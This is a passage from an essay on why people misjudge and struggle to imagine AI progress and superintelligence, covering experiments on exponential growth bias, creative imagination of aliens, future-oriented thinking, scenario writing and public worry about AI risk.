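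| What participants estimated | Correct answer | Median answer, growth rates | Median answer, doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast spread | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases after 30 days, slow spread | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing the spread | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to a million cases, fast spread | 30 | 30 | 30 |
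| Days to a million cases, slow spread | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Days gained by slowing the spread | 50 | 60 | 50 |

In the fast case, straight-line growth would give about 8,600 cases after 30 days, so the median answer of 15,000 was far closer to that figure than to the correct one. The 256,000 looks more like an attempt at doubling, because rounding 974 up to 1,000 and doubling it eight times instead of ten gives that number.

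People estimated time much better, probably because missing two doublings makes the number of cases wrong by a factor of four but the date wrong by only six days. Even so, 42 per cent of those who saw growth rates thought it would take more than 30 days to reach a million cases, as did 21 per cent of those who saw doubling times.

Knowing about the bias gave little protection. At the end, participants looked at the fast-growth question again and said how they thought the others had answered it. Among those who had estimated cases, 83 per cent of the growth-rate group thought most people had answered too low, but 90 per cent of the group had done so themselves. In the doubling-time group, the figures were 91 per cent and 67 per cent. This was in late March 2020, when newspapers were full of exponential curves. In their 2021 analysis of the same experiment, Schonger and Sele compare the bias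 to an optical illusion, which doesn't go away when the viewer knows about it. They recommend converting growth rates into doubling times by dividing 72 by the percentage. Growth of 9 per cent a day means a doubling about every eight days.

Growth can also be hard to read from a graph. Each step up a linear scale adds the same amount, while each step up a logarithmic scale multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic graph. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, showed 99 students in Vilnius the same invented case numbers for three countries on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. When asked to read a value off the graph, 86 per cent were right on the linear scale and 42 per cent on the logarithmic one. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble,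 96 per cent were right on the logarithmic scale and 60 per cent on the linear one.

Computer science students did no better at first than students of foreign languages, but they gained more from a two-slide lesson. On the linear scale, where the correct forecast was 640 cases, the computer science students' average forecast rose from 414 to 615 after the lesson, while the language students' rose from 282 to 406.

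*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, another experiment from the pandemic, also found that people underestimated growth most on linear scales. But the students in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' study overestimated growth when they forecast a number on the logarithmic scale. Advocates of the Singularity have long favoured logarithmic charts. People who read about accelerating change in a news story may expect too little of it, but could easily expect too much if they see it as a straight line on one of Kurzweil's graphs.

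### A test on judgments of AI

None of these experiments was about AI. Meikle (2018) tried to connect their findings to AI in six online studies of Americans, reported in *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah.

For the first study, 213 people were asked in September 2017 when computers would manage each of twelve tasks, or whether they already had. Meikle judged that computers had already done four of them, but the median answer was 2020 for beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. Between 5 and 15 per cent of participants, depending on the task, said computers would never do it.

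Meikle takes this as support for the idea that people underestimate AI because they underestimate exponential growth, but it is weak support. Someone who doesn't know that a computer won a poker tournament in January has missed a piece of news, and a better grasp of exponential growth wouldn't have helped them know it. The cancer item is also doubtful. The dissertation's example is IBM's Watson, which proposed the same treatments as doctors in 99 per cent of cases, but proposing treatments is a different task from identifying the disease.

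The third study, on bank deposits, shows the bias clearly. Each of 455 people guessed what $1 would be worth after 20 and 40 years at one of six rates of return. At 10 per cent a year, 61 per cent guessed too low for 20 years and 79 per cent for 40. The correct answer for 20 years is $6.73, and the median error was $3.73, exactly the error someone would make by adding ten cents a year and answering $3. At 100 per cent a year, more than nine in ten guessed too low. The correct answer for 40 years is $1.1 trillion, and the median error was about the same, so the typical guess was a negligible fraction of the correct answer.

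The second study is the most direct test of whether the bias carries over to AI forecasts. Meikle asked 388 members of the public questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts, and predicted that the public would give later dates than the experts, but they gave earlier ones. For a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, the public's median date for a 50 per cent chance was 2040, and the experts' was 2045. For a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell it from a person by typed conversation, the dates were 2030 and 2040. The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, before much of the progress that the public had since heard about, so the two groups weren't quite comparable. Still, the results give no sign that linear thinking leads the public to expect these machines later than experts do.

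The Swiss experiment suggests this is because Meikle's participants gave dates, and people make smaller errors when they estimate dates than when they estimate amounts. Most public argument about AI is also about dates, so exponential growth bias may distort it less than the experiments with deposits and diseases suggest. The bias should be worst when people estimate how much more capable AI will be in ten years.

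In the remaining studies, Meikle tested whether people resist conclusions they dislike. In one, 802 people estimated how intelligent computers are compared with either humans or chimpanzees, and how fast computers are improving. Meikle then compounded each person's own answers over 50 years. Someone who thought that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improve by 50 per cent a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans by the end. On a seven-point scale, agreement with the result averaged 4.29 for the comparison with humans and 4.54 for chimpanzees. Among people who chose the faster rates, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Poor arithmetic can't easily explain the gap, because Meikle did the calculation for everyone. In another study, 639 people agreed less with forecasts of AI progress that came with an unpleasant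 consequence than with the same forecasts on their own (3.66 against 4.16), while a pleasant consequence made no difference.

The last study combined the two biases. Its 909 participants were told that computers would either help with or take over 50,000 American jobs in 2018, and that the number would rise each year by 50,000, by 10 per cent or by 50 per cent. They then rated a statement about the year by which this would cover essentially all jobs. They accepted the statement more readily when computers would help than when they would take over, and when growth was slow than when it was fast. But the slow version gave the year as 4516, so agreeing with it committed participants to little. The fast version gave 2055, although growth of 50 per cent a year from 50,000 would pass all 125 million jobs by 2038. Meikle had also expected the growth bias to be stronger for bad outcomes, but found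 no such effect.

The dissertation doesn't test whether the people who are worst at estimating compounding growth also expect the least from AI. A similar study of the pandemic by Banerjee and colleagues found that people who made larger errors about the spread of the disease also reported taking fewer precautions, though this doesn't show that one caused the other.

### Forecasts and what happened

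Experienced forecasters have underestimated AI too. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

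Exponential growth bias would lead forecasters to underestimate progress, but other explanations predict the same error. Superforecasters are used to working with numbers, yet they predicted the Olympiad result less accurately than the experts did, which suggests that they lacked inside knowledge more than that they misjudged compounding. Extending a curve might not have helped much, because the systems that reached gold relied on reasoning methods that arrived in 2024, and a forecaster in 2022 would have had to guess that something like them was coming.

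Forecasters have also overestimated the speed of progress. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Meikle reports asking Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90 per cent of the miles driven in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from a hundred members of the public was 2055. Meikle treated the difference as a sign that the public was unprepared, but in 2026 people still do nearly all the driving, and the public's date looks more plausible.

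Computing power compounded throughout the decades between Simon and Newell's forecast and Deep Blue's victory. But to predict when something will be achieved, a forecaster has to know how much of the compounding quantity it requires as well as how fast that quantity grows. If a task needs a thousand times more than expected, it will be achieved about ten doublings late. That is twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years, and a little over three if it doubles every four months. Exponential growth bias affects only the estimate of growth, so a forecaster who calculates compounding perfectly can still get the date wrong by decades by misjudging the requirement.

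Expecting growth to follow a straight line is a mistake only when the growth really compounds. World population was about 3.0 billion in 1960 and 4.4 billion in 1980. A straight line through those two figures gives 7.2 billion for 2020, and an exponential curve gives 9.5 billion. The actual figure was about 7.9 billion, so the straight line came closer. Anyone who blames doubts about the Singularity on exponential growth bias is assuming that AI progress will keep compounding, which is usually the point in dispute.

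Even someone who forecasts a quantity correctly can't tell from the figure alone what the world will be like. In 1970 a careful engineer could have projected the doubling of transistor counts forty years ahead and got the number about right, but could not have worked out from it why people would want to carry a telephone with more computing power than all the machines that had helped send astronauts to the Moon.

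## Why people picture new minds and new worlds as versions of familiar ones

To picture daily life from a forecast about computing power, people have to imagine things they have never seen. Psychologists have studied how people do this, often by asking them to invent animals that might live on other planets.

### Animals from another planet

In 1994 the American psychologist Thomas Ward published a series of experiments in which college students imagined, drew and described animals that might live on a distant planet. *Conceptual priming in a generative problem-solving task* (Marsh, Bink and Hicks, 1999) reports that the students drew creatures much like those on Earth, although nobody knows what animals on another planet would be like. The creatures had matching left and right sides, sense organs, and limbs for moving about and handling things. People rarely mention symmetry when they list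 the features of animals, so the students probably drew it without considering an alternative.

Ward used the term structured imagination for the finding that people build imagined things from the features of familiar categories. In a later version of the task, 71 students pictured a planet very different from Earth and drew one of its animals. Of the animals they drew, 99 per cent had at least one ordinary sense organ, 97 per cent had arms, legs, wings or fins, and 91 per cent were symmetrical. Just over two thirds of the students said they had started from real animals, usually the ones that come to mind first when people list animals. Ward's explanation is that inventing something from nothing is hard, so most people take the first example they think of and change it.

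Asking people to be more original has only a modest effect. According to Marsh and colleagues, the earthly features persisted when Ward asked students for creatures beyond their wildest imagination, and again in 1997, when he and Cynthia Sifonis asked for animals "wildly different" from those on Earth. When Ward told students inventing alien fruit not to feel bound by what fruit is like on Earth, the share who started from a real fruit fell from 66 to 48 per cent. Asking them to be creative made no clear difference.

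Ward also asked students to design hand tools for intelligent aliens, and told about half of them that the aliens had no limbs. Students in both groups relied on familiar tools about equally often, and the hammer was the most popular starting point, even though the lack of limbs should have ruled it out for the limbless aliens. Students designing for those aliens mostly left off the handle, and many added a mouthpiece or a harness, but they otherwise kept the familiar design.

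Science-fiction writers have far more practice, but Ward found the same tendency in the creatures they had invented. Writers have good reason to do this, since readers need characters they can follow. Even the boldest exceptions keep something familiar. The alien in Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud* (1957) is an enormous cloud of gas, but it learns English and chats with the scientists. The human characters in Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961) never manage to understand its intelligent ocean, but Lem has the ocean make copies of people they remember so that they have someone to talk to.

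Some of Ward's results have a simpler explanation. He asked for an animal, and people may reasonably think that something without senses or limbs hardly counts as one. It is also unclear whether the students guessed badly. Eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth because seeing is useful wherever there is light, and a symmetrical body moves easily in a straight line, so real alien animals might well have these features too. The experiments show where people's ideas come from, but we can't tell whether those ideas are wrong without real aliens to compare them with.

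People can also combine familiar things in ways that no single model explains. Birdsell (2019), in *Creative Cognition*, gave the alien task to students in an English writing class at a Japanese university and got 25 complete answers. Eyes appeared on 88 per cent of the creatures and legs on 72 per cent. One student drew a lizard whose leaf-shaped ears made energy from sunlight. A fifth of the students chose a stranger shape, such as a balloon, a dust particle or a bar of chocolate, but the chocolate bar still had eyes, arms and legs. Shen and Gil (2023), in *How to Build a Hybrid*, accept that hybrids are a problem for Ward's account because they don't come from any one familiar thing, but argue that people still put them together according to five abstract patterns, involving properties such as symmetry and which way up the parts go.

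### From intelligent aliens to superintelligence

When people imagine a creature, one detail can lead them to add a whole set of others. Students added beaks when Ward asked for creatures with feathers. Marsh and colleagues report that when he asked for intelligent creatures, students more often drew humanoid figures with clothes and other possessions.

A further experiment tested which details have this effect. One group of students rated how central various attributes are to being human, and another group drew aliens that had some of those attributes. Students gave more human bodies to aliens with intelligence, emotional complexity or opposable thumbs, all rated as highly central, than to aliens with less central attributes. An intelligent creature doesn't need two legs or a face, so people seem to have used the only highly intelligent species they know as the model for the rest of the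 body.

If an intelligent alien makes people think of a human being, a superintelligent machine may too. They might picture a genius, a tyrant or a robot from a film, even though a program running in a data centre needs no body and may have nothing like a personality. This is an inference from the alien experiments, which did not involve machines.

Imagining a machine with human motives would mislead people more than imagining it with a human body. In 2008 Yudkowsky discussed old magazine covers on which a monstrous alien carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists gave the aliens inhuman bodies but assumed they would find human women attractive. A story in which a machine wants revenge on its makers, or resents working for them, may make the same mistake. Present AI systems learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so there is some basis for picturing them talking like people.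 But their conversation is a poor guide to how much more capable their successors could become, or what those successors would try to do.

Pew Research Center's *Chatbots are most commonly top of mind when Americans think of AI* (2026) reports that 29 per cent of American adults named chatbots as the first type of technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, while 8 per cent named robots or science fiction. In OpenAI's *R2 or T2?*, another survey from the past two years, 65 per cent of American adults reported often or sometimes seeing fictional AI in films. But film robots are evidently not most people's first thought, probably because so many people now use real AI.

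Other researchers have used less direct questions, because people find it hard to put their ideas about AI into words. *From tools to thieves* (2025) asked Americans for metaphors, and the answers included an assistant, a friend, a robot, an animal and a mirror. *Reflection of its Creators*, by Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues, interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts, and found that ideas about humanness were central for both groups. Expertise evidently doesn't stop people from comparing AI with themselves, though the comparison can also bring out the differences.

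Survey questions about the more distant future tend to describe that future for respondents. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, asked whether AI would lead to "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control", and if so, when. A respondent who expected superintelligence to stay under control had to answer no. *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, by Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, reports Americans' forecasts from 2021 and 2023 about a world the researchers had chosen, in which sentient AI is widespread. None of these surveys asked people to draw or describe a superintelligence for themselves. If people start from whatever comes to mind most easily, as Ward's finding suggests, many of them should now picture a superintelligence as a much better chatbot, whereas their parents would have pictured a metal man.

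People can also pick up a general theme, such as hostility, from examples without noticing. Marsh and colleagues showed 23 students three invented space creatures, all with fangs, spikes and weapons, and told them not to copy anything. The students gave their own creatures more of these features than 21 others who had seen no examples. They also added more horns, claws and armour, which none of the examples had. On average, their creatures had 12 per cent of these three features, against 3 per cent in the other group. Of the 142 people who saw the hostile examples across three experiments, only four both mentioned hostility and named a feature the creatures shared.

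Unscrambling hostile sentences had a similar effect on students who saw no pictures. That result calls for more caution, because Randy McCarthy and colleagues found almost no effect in 2018 when they organised a large replication of an earlier experiment that used such sentences to influence how people judge a stranger. Seeing pictures is also closer to watching films. Someone who has watched several films about murderous machines may give an imagined superintelligence hostile traits that appeared in none of those films, and believe the idea was their own.

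### How far ahead people can see

Imagining a whole future is a bigger task than imagining one creature. For *Cognitive representations of the future*, Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people from 24 countries online. When they heard the word "future", half thought of a time no more than ten years away. Respondents' ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years.

In *Thinking About the Future*, a second analysis of the survey, Tonn and Conrad (2007) report that respondents rated how clearly they could imagine ten periods, from the coming year to more than a thousand years ahead. Clarity declined gradually, with the next two to five years still clear and a much greater fading beginning at ten to twenty. But a clear picture can still be wrong. The survey ran from January to April 2004, and Facebook opened to its first users that February. To be right about life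 five years later, a respondent would have needed to picture social media and the iPhone.

The respondents were not typical of the world's population. The researchers first emailed their own contacts and asked them to pass the survey on. Three quarters of the people who answered were from the United States, and nearly half had a postgraduate degree. They probably had more practice than most people at thinking about the future, so a representative sample might well have been unable to imagine as far ahead.

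On average, respondents expected humanity's future to be radically different, but were much less inclined to say this of their own future. These answers could be consistent, since humanity has far longer ahead of it than any one person. But people may also imagine great change happening to the world while their own lives go on much as before. Those who expected humanity's future to be radically different also reported imagining the future slightly less clearly.

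Even when people can imagine something clearly, they often picture a typical version of it. *Prototypical prospection* (Kane, Van Boven and McGraw, 2012) reports four experiments comparing how people picture everyday events in the future and in the past. In the first, 56 students imagined three encounters with homeless people, either in the past year or in the coming one. Those looking ahead rated the three people as more alike and closer to the "average homeless person". In the second, 73 adults described ordering pizza, and future occasions again resembled one another more than past ones. The future orders also seemed more typical, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

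In the third experiment, 76 students chose between two descriptions of ordinary actions. Making a list, for example, could be "writing things down" or "getting organized". They chose the more abstract description 73 per cent of the time for future actions and 62 per cent for past ones. In the fourth, 38 students drew a tropical holiday set either a year ago or a year ahead. Another 21 people compared the drawings in pairs, one past and one future, without knowing how they differed. They judged the future holiday more typical 58.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

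These effects are small, and the comparison isn't purely between imagination and memory. The students who drew a past holiday had been told to imagine taking one exactly a year before, so some of them were probably adapting a memory of another trip. But the effects are all in the same direction, and people had plenty of experience with the events. They could have imagined next week's pizza by recalling the details of last week's, but they relied more on a general idea of how such things go. Nobody has memories of life with superintelligence, so a general idea is all people have, and they must have got it from films, books or the news.

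Kane and colleagues also report that people found it easier to think of their next visit to the dentist than to recall their last one. A mental picture that comes easily can therefore contain little detail. For example, a person may feel that they have imagined a future when they have only summarised it as "robots will do all the work, and everyone will be rich".

### When everything changes at once

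People usually imagine one change and keep the rest of life fixed. Psychologists call this focalism. In an example that Kane and colleagues discuss, people expect to be happier in California than in the American Midwest because they think about the weather. They overlook friends, errands and other parts of daily life that differ much less between the two places.

The American cartoon series *The Jetsons* (1962) did the same with a whole society. The family has a flying car and a robot maid, but the father still works in an office for a boss who shouts, and the mother keeps house. The writers did this deliberately, as a joke about suburban life, but the show is still a good illustration because the family roles they kept were the part of family life that changed most in the following decades.

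Holding everything else constant works well when imagining a small change. Someone who imagines a faster train can safely assume they will still have the same job to travel to and the same reasons for going. The Singularity would change too many things at once for this to work. If machines did most work better than people, schools would have to prepare children for something else. Governments that depend on taxing wages would need another source of money. Friendship and marriage might change once everyone had a patient and clever machine to talk to.

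The number of possible combinations of changes also grows quickly. If ten parts of life might each change or stay the same, there are only ten separate changes to imagine, but 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. Many of these can't be worked out by imagining each change separately, because one change alters the effect of another. For example, losing a job would matter less if people didn't need wages to eat.

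People's own wants may also change, which they tend to overlook even in ordinary life. *The End of History Illusion* (Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson, 2013) compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. At every age from 18 to 68, people predicted less change in their personality, values and tastes than the older group reported. The older group may have exaggerated, since memory of one's earlier self is unreliable. But if the finding is right, anyone who asks "would I like living in that world?" is probably judging it by wants that will have changed somewhat by then.

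The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by imagining the result. She gives the example of an offer to become a vampire. People can't know beforehand what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what they care about, so their present tastes are a poor guide to whether they would enjoy it. Her everyday example is having a first child. Future parents can at least ask other parents about it and watch how they live, but nobody has lived through the Singularity. Altering people's minds, as Kurzweil proposes, would make Paul's problem worse, but even people with unaltered minds would form new wants in a world where their old ones were easy to satisfy or no longer made sense.

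### A century in a decade

To help readers grasp change on this scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask them to imagine the technological and social changes of the century since 1925 happening ten times as fast. Each event would then occur a tenth as many years after the start of 1925 as it actually did.

| Event | Actual date | Date in the compressed century |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Crash | October 1929 | June 1925 |
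| Start of the Second World War | September 1939 | June 1926 |
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | January 1927 |
| Contraceptive pill approved in the US | mid-1960 | July 1928 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | October 1928 |
| First Moon landing | July 1969 | June 1929 |
| World Wide Web opens to the public | August 1991 | August 1931 |
| Release of ChatGPT | November 2022 | October 1934 |

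MacAskill and Moorhouse's main concern is that people would think and argue at their usual speed while the events they had to respond to came ten times faster. At that pace, the Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy and his advisers cooled down and changed their minds during the crisis in 1962, but they would have little time to do so in 31 hours.

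Institutions with a fixed calendar would fall behind in the same way. Calvin Coolidge's full term as US president ran from March 1925 to March 1929. In the compressed century, those four years contain forty years of change, including the Depression, the Second World War, the atomic bomb and the end of most of Europe's empires. American voters get only two national elections in that time, one in November 1926, in the middle of the war, and one in November 1928, a few weeks after the Cuban missile crisis. A student who starts a seven-year medical training in January 1925, before penicillin, qualifies into the medicine of 1995.

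The compressed century also gives another way to read the web survey. If people have trouble picturing the future beyond 15 to 20 years because too much will have changed by then, at ten times the speed they would have trouble beyond 18 to 24 months. Nobody has tested this. The limit might instead depend on calendar time, because people plan around things like children growing up, which would take as long as ever.

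The exercise speeds up everything equally, but a real acceleration would be uneven. Children would still need years to grow up, and concrete would still need weeks to reach its full strength. Attitudes change partly because older generations die, and faster research wouldn't speed that up. The strain would come from new technology arriving in a society that had barely had time to react to the last one, so the exercise leaves out part of what it is meant to illustrate.

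The compressed century also makes the future easier to picture than it should be. Readers already know what a Moon landing and a website are, so they can enjoy the odd dates without having to invent anything. A person in 1925 would have had only the dates and some puzzling names. Everyone in the compressed century is also human, so no one has to deal with a mind much cleverer than their own. The exercise therefore gives a good sense of accelerating change but little sense of Vinge's event horizon.

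### Games and written scenarios

The best-tested remedy for focalism is "defocusing", in which people consider what else will be going on around an important event before they predict how they will feel about it. Kane and colleagues describe experiments in which this made people's predictions less extreme. Someone trying to imagine life with superintelligence could likewise write out an ordinary Tuesday, from waking up to going to bed, before thinking about the machines. But defocusing works because most of an ordinary day goes on as before, whatever the event is. If the whole day might change, the exercise gives people better questions, such as why they would get up at seven, but not the answers.

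Role-playing lets several people work on those questions together. In the simulation game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as governments and AI companies, making decisions in turns while a facilitator works out what happens next. A player who has planned carefully for one development then has to cope with what the others did in the meantime, which is hard to imagine alone. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games played over four years. They report that races between players often made the situation less stable, that agreements were hard to keep, and that unexpected crises could change the whole course of a game. They think the game was good at showing people how complicated AI policy is.

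That is the judgment of people who run the game, and they didn't compare players with people who had spent the same time reading or talking. Better evidence comes from another kind of role-play. In 2002 the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested three ways of predicting how six real conflicts had ended. People using their unaided judgment were right 28 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. Game theorists were right 37 per cent of the time, and groups who acted out the conflict 64 per cent. Acting out other people's positions can evidently reveal things that thinking about them doesn't. But Green's participants were playing other humans in disputes over familiar things such as pay, whereas someone playing a superintelligence can't make it cleverer than they are themselves.

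Detailed written scenarios can reach far more people. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-writers published in April 2025. It describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month, and has one ending in which AI developers race ahead and another in which they slow down. Writers of scenarios have to be specific. They must turn a phrase like "rapid progress" into a particular month in which particular people learn something and decide what to do about it, and readers can then object to the details. Tonn and Conrad suggest that writing scenarios could significantly improve people's ability to imagine the future. They didn't test this, but they found that respondents who thought about the future more often also imagined it more clearly.

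A vivid story can also make others harder to think of. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 for their title because it was the single year they thought most likely, though some of them expected the main events to come somewhat later. Many readers still took the title as a firm prediction. Even people who don't believe such a story may start from it when they try to imagine something else. The hostile space creatures had this effect on students who had been told not to copy them. Marsh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which engineering students who saw a flawed example product repeated its flaws in their own designs.

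Reading several scenarios can help, but less so if they share the same assumptions. The students in the space-creature experiment saw three different examples and picked up the features that all three had in common. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the autumn of 2027, including a race between the United States and China and a single American company in the lead. A reader who compares them will think about whether to slow down, but may never ask what would happen if nobody were racing.

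## Fear, hope and the sense that it is not real

A reader can follow *AI 2027* month by month, find no mistake in it, and then go back to planning next summer's holiday. They can picture the future it describes and may even agree with the forecast, but it still doesn't feel like something that will happen to them.

### Testimony from people who accept the argument

In his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes taking the risk seriously without it feeling real. At a picnic-like gathering in 2013, he first heard that AI might destroy humanity, and he laughed and asked if it would be like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and found the argument strong enough to take seriously. But he could picture almost nothing when he thought about AI, whereas nuclear war made him think of burning cities. He asked someone at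 a research institute how to imagine AI killing everyone, and they answered "whirling knives".

He met some people in the field who were terrified or depressed, and many others who weren't, because "their head was convinced, but not their gut". He came to believe it in his own gut when he tried the new language models of the early 2020s, although they were about as good as he had expected. Around the same time, he had a nightmare in which a newly launched AI wrote each person in the room a message revealing things about them that it couldn't have known. Although he was one of the people who had predicted such things in waking life, in the dream he thought, "it's just like they said".

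Carlsmith thinks this gap can distort the probabilities people give. Suppose someone is 80 per cent sure that a coming AI model will be frighteningly clever. If they saw that it was, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50 per cent, and if they saw that it wasn't, at 10 per cent. Their overall estimate now should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10, or 42 per cent. But the model doesn't exist yet, so when they try to judge how dangerous a frighteningly clever one would be, they feel little and say 20 per cent instead of 50. This lowers their overall estimate to 18 per cent. When the model arrives, their estimate jumps, even though the model is no cleverer than they expected.

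He believes he made this mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance that anyone would build the relevant systems by then at 65 per cent. These figures imply that, if faced with such systems, he would be about 92 per cent confident that humanity would be all right. He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

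It can be reasonable to expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about someone in a boat who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill them. Their chance of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign that says so, and if no sign appears, their chance of dying rises to 10 per cent. They can consistently expect that rise. But nobody can consistently think their estimate will more likely than not double. The average of their possible future estimates would then be higher than their present estimate, so they ought to raise the present one now.

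Other people have asked for help in feeling the danger they believe in. *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, asks for a description that would arouse as much fear as being trapped in a lion's den. It quotes the writer Sam Harris, who was "freaked out by my inability to marshal the appropriate emotional response" to AI. The poster compares the usual arguments to an odourless gas, which people can't detect until someone adds a smell. After watching many hours of experts discussing extinction, the poster had seen very few whose emotions seemed to fit the subject, whereas people who feared for their jobs sounded as sad and angry as one would expect.

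One commenter recommended a story by Yudkowsky in which humanity outwits much slower aliens. The poster had already watched an animated version, which made superintelligence easier to grasp, but had then forgotten about it. Another commenter replied that if the right response was depression, they were happy to keep "some intellectual distance".

A student who did come to feel it would probably agree. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, the student's reply to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes realising at gut level, about six months earlier, that they would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. They became depressed, lost much of their motivation to work and put off their exams. They did examine their beliefs about AI more closely, but thought the harm far outweighed this benefit, since they had always been good at acting on beliefs they didn't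 feel. They also had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, so their experience may not be typical.

Severin Field, a doctoral student who studies AI risk, has a related difficulty. He sees no reason in principle why machines couldn't surpass people in every domain, but he calls the future of human resilience "unbelievably difficult to fathom" (Field, 2026). He seems to mean that he can't predict or picture it, and he doesn't mention a lack of feeling about it.

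This testimony comes from a self-selected group. People who write about AI risk on these sites usually take it seriously, and someone puzzled by their own lack of fear has more reason to post about it than someone whose feelings match their beliefs. The posts are good evidence that some people believe in the risk without feeling afraid, but not of how common this is.

### Two older accounts of shock

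In *Future Shock* (1970), the American writer Alvin Toffler described the stress and disorientation of people who go through too much change in too short a time. He modelled the idea on culture shock, but people whose own society has changed can't go home as a traveller can. If future shock explained reactions to AI, distress would be greatest among people whose lives AI had already changed the most. The idea fits Stiegler's overwhelmed characters well, but it doesn't explain why someone is unmoved by a change that hasn't happened yet.

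Yudkowsky's "future shock levels" (1999) concern ideas, which can shock people well before they are realized. His scale runs from level 0, for people comfortable with the technology around them, to level 4, for those who can contemplate the Singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* invited readers to find the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested that lower levels would seem boring and higher ones "flaky". On a mailing list in 2000, Yudkowsky explained that the scale was meant to measure what people could take in stride, not what they knew about. He put New Agers at about minus 3 because pyramids could still impress them.

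He advised against introducing anyone to ideas more than one level above their own, since they might believe the ideas but would be frightened by them. The warning is sensible, but Carlsmith's story illustrates a weakness in the scale. Someone who is calm because they have come to terms with the Singularity would score a 4, and so would someone who is calm because the idea hasn't sunk in.

### How worried the public is

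In polls, many people say they worry about superintelligence. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, 43 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults. About 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

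People agree less about when it might come. In 2023, respondents to the American survey project that Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis draw on gave a median forecast of five years for AI to become sentient, though a sentient machine needn't be superintelligent. *When Will AI Transform Society?* found that the Swedish public tended to consider transformative AI unlikely. People who rated their knowledge of AI more highly expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later.

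People worry more about harms that are closer and easier to describe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people were shown news headlines. Some headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, and others described its present harms or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a survey of Americans, almost 40 per cent were "extremely concerned" and another 18 per cent "very concerned" that someone might use faked photos or recordings to manipulate an election. Fewer than 30 per cent were extremely or very concerned about robots caring for the elderly.

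A person who worries little about superintelligence may think it won't happen. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and feels calm has feelings that match their beliefs, so their calm isn't an emotional obstacle. If this is the usual reason for calm, calm people should give low probabilities of catastrophe when asked, and those who change their minds should become frightened.

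*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether they agreed that "we can always just turn off our AI's if they behave badly". Fifteen per cent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors) agreed, compared with 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. The less familiar group may be calm because they expect an off switch to work. But the result doesn't show that learning about oversight would change their minds, since people who are already worried have more reason to study it.

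A survey can show a gap between belief and feeling only if it measures both in the same person. Most polls about superintelligence measure only one, so their results can't distinguish people who are relaxed because they are sceptical from people who believe it will happen but feel nothing about it.

### Distance

Psychological distance is how far away something feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. According to an influential theory by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant things in general terms and near ones in detail. Superintelligence can seem distant in every way, as something that may happen one day, in a data centre somewhere, to "humanity". If distance explains the lack of feeling, the same harm should move people less when it is further in the future, even if they expect it to be just as bad, and imagining it in detail should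 bring back some of the feeling.

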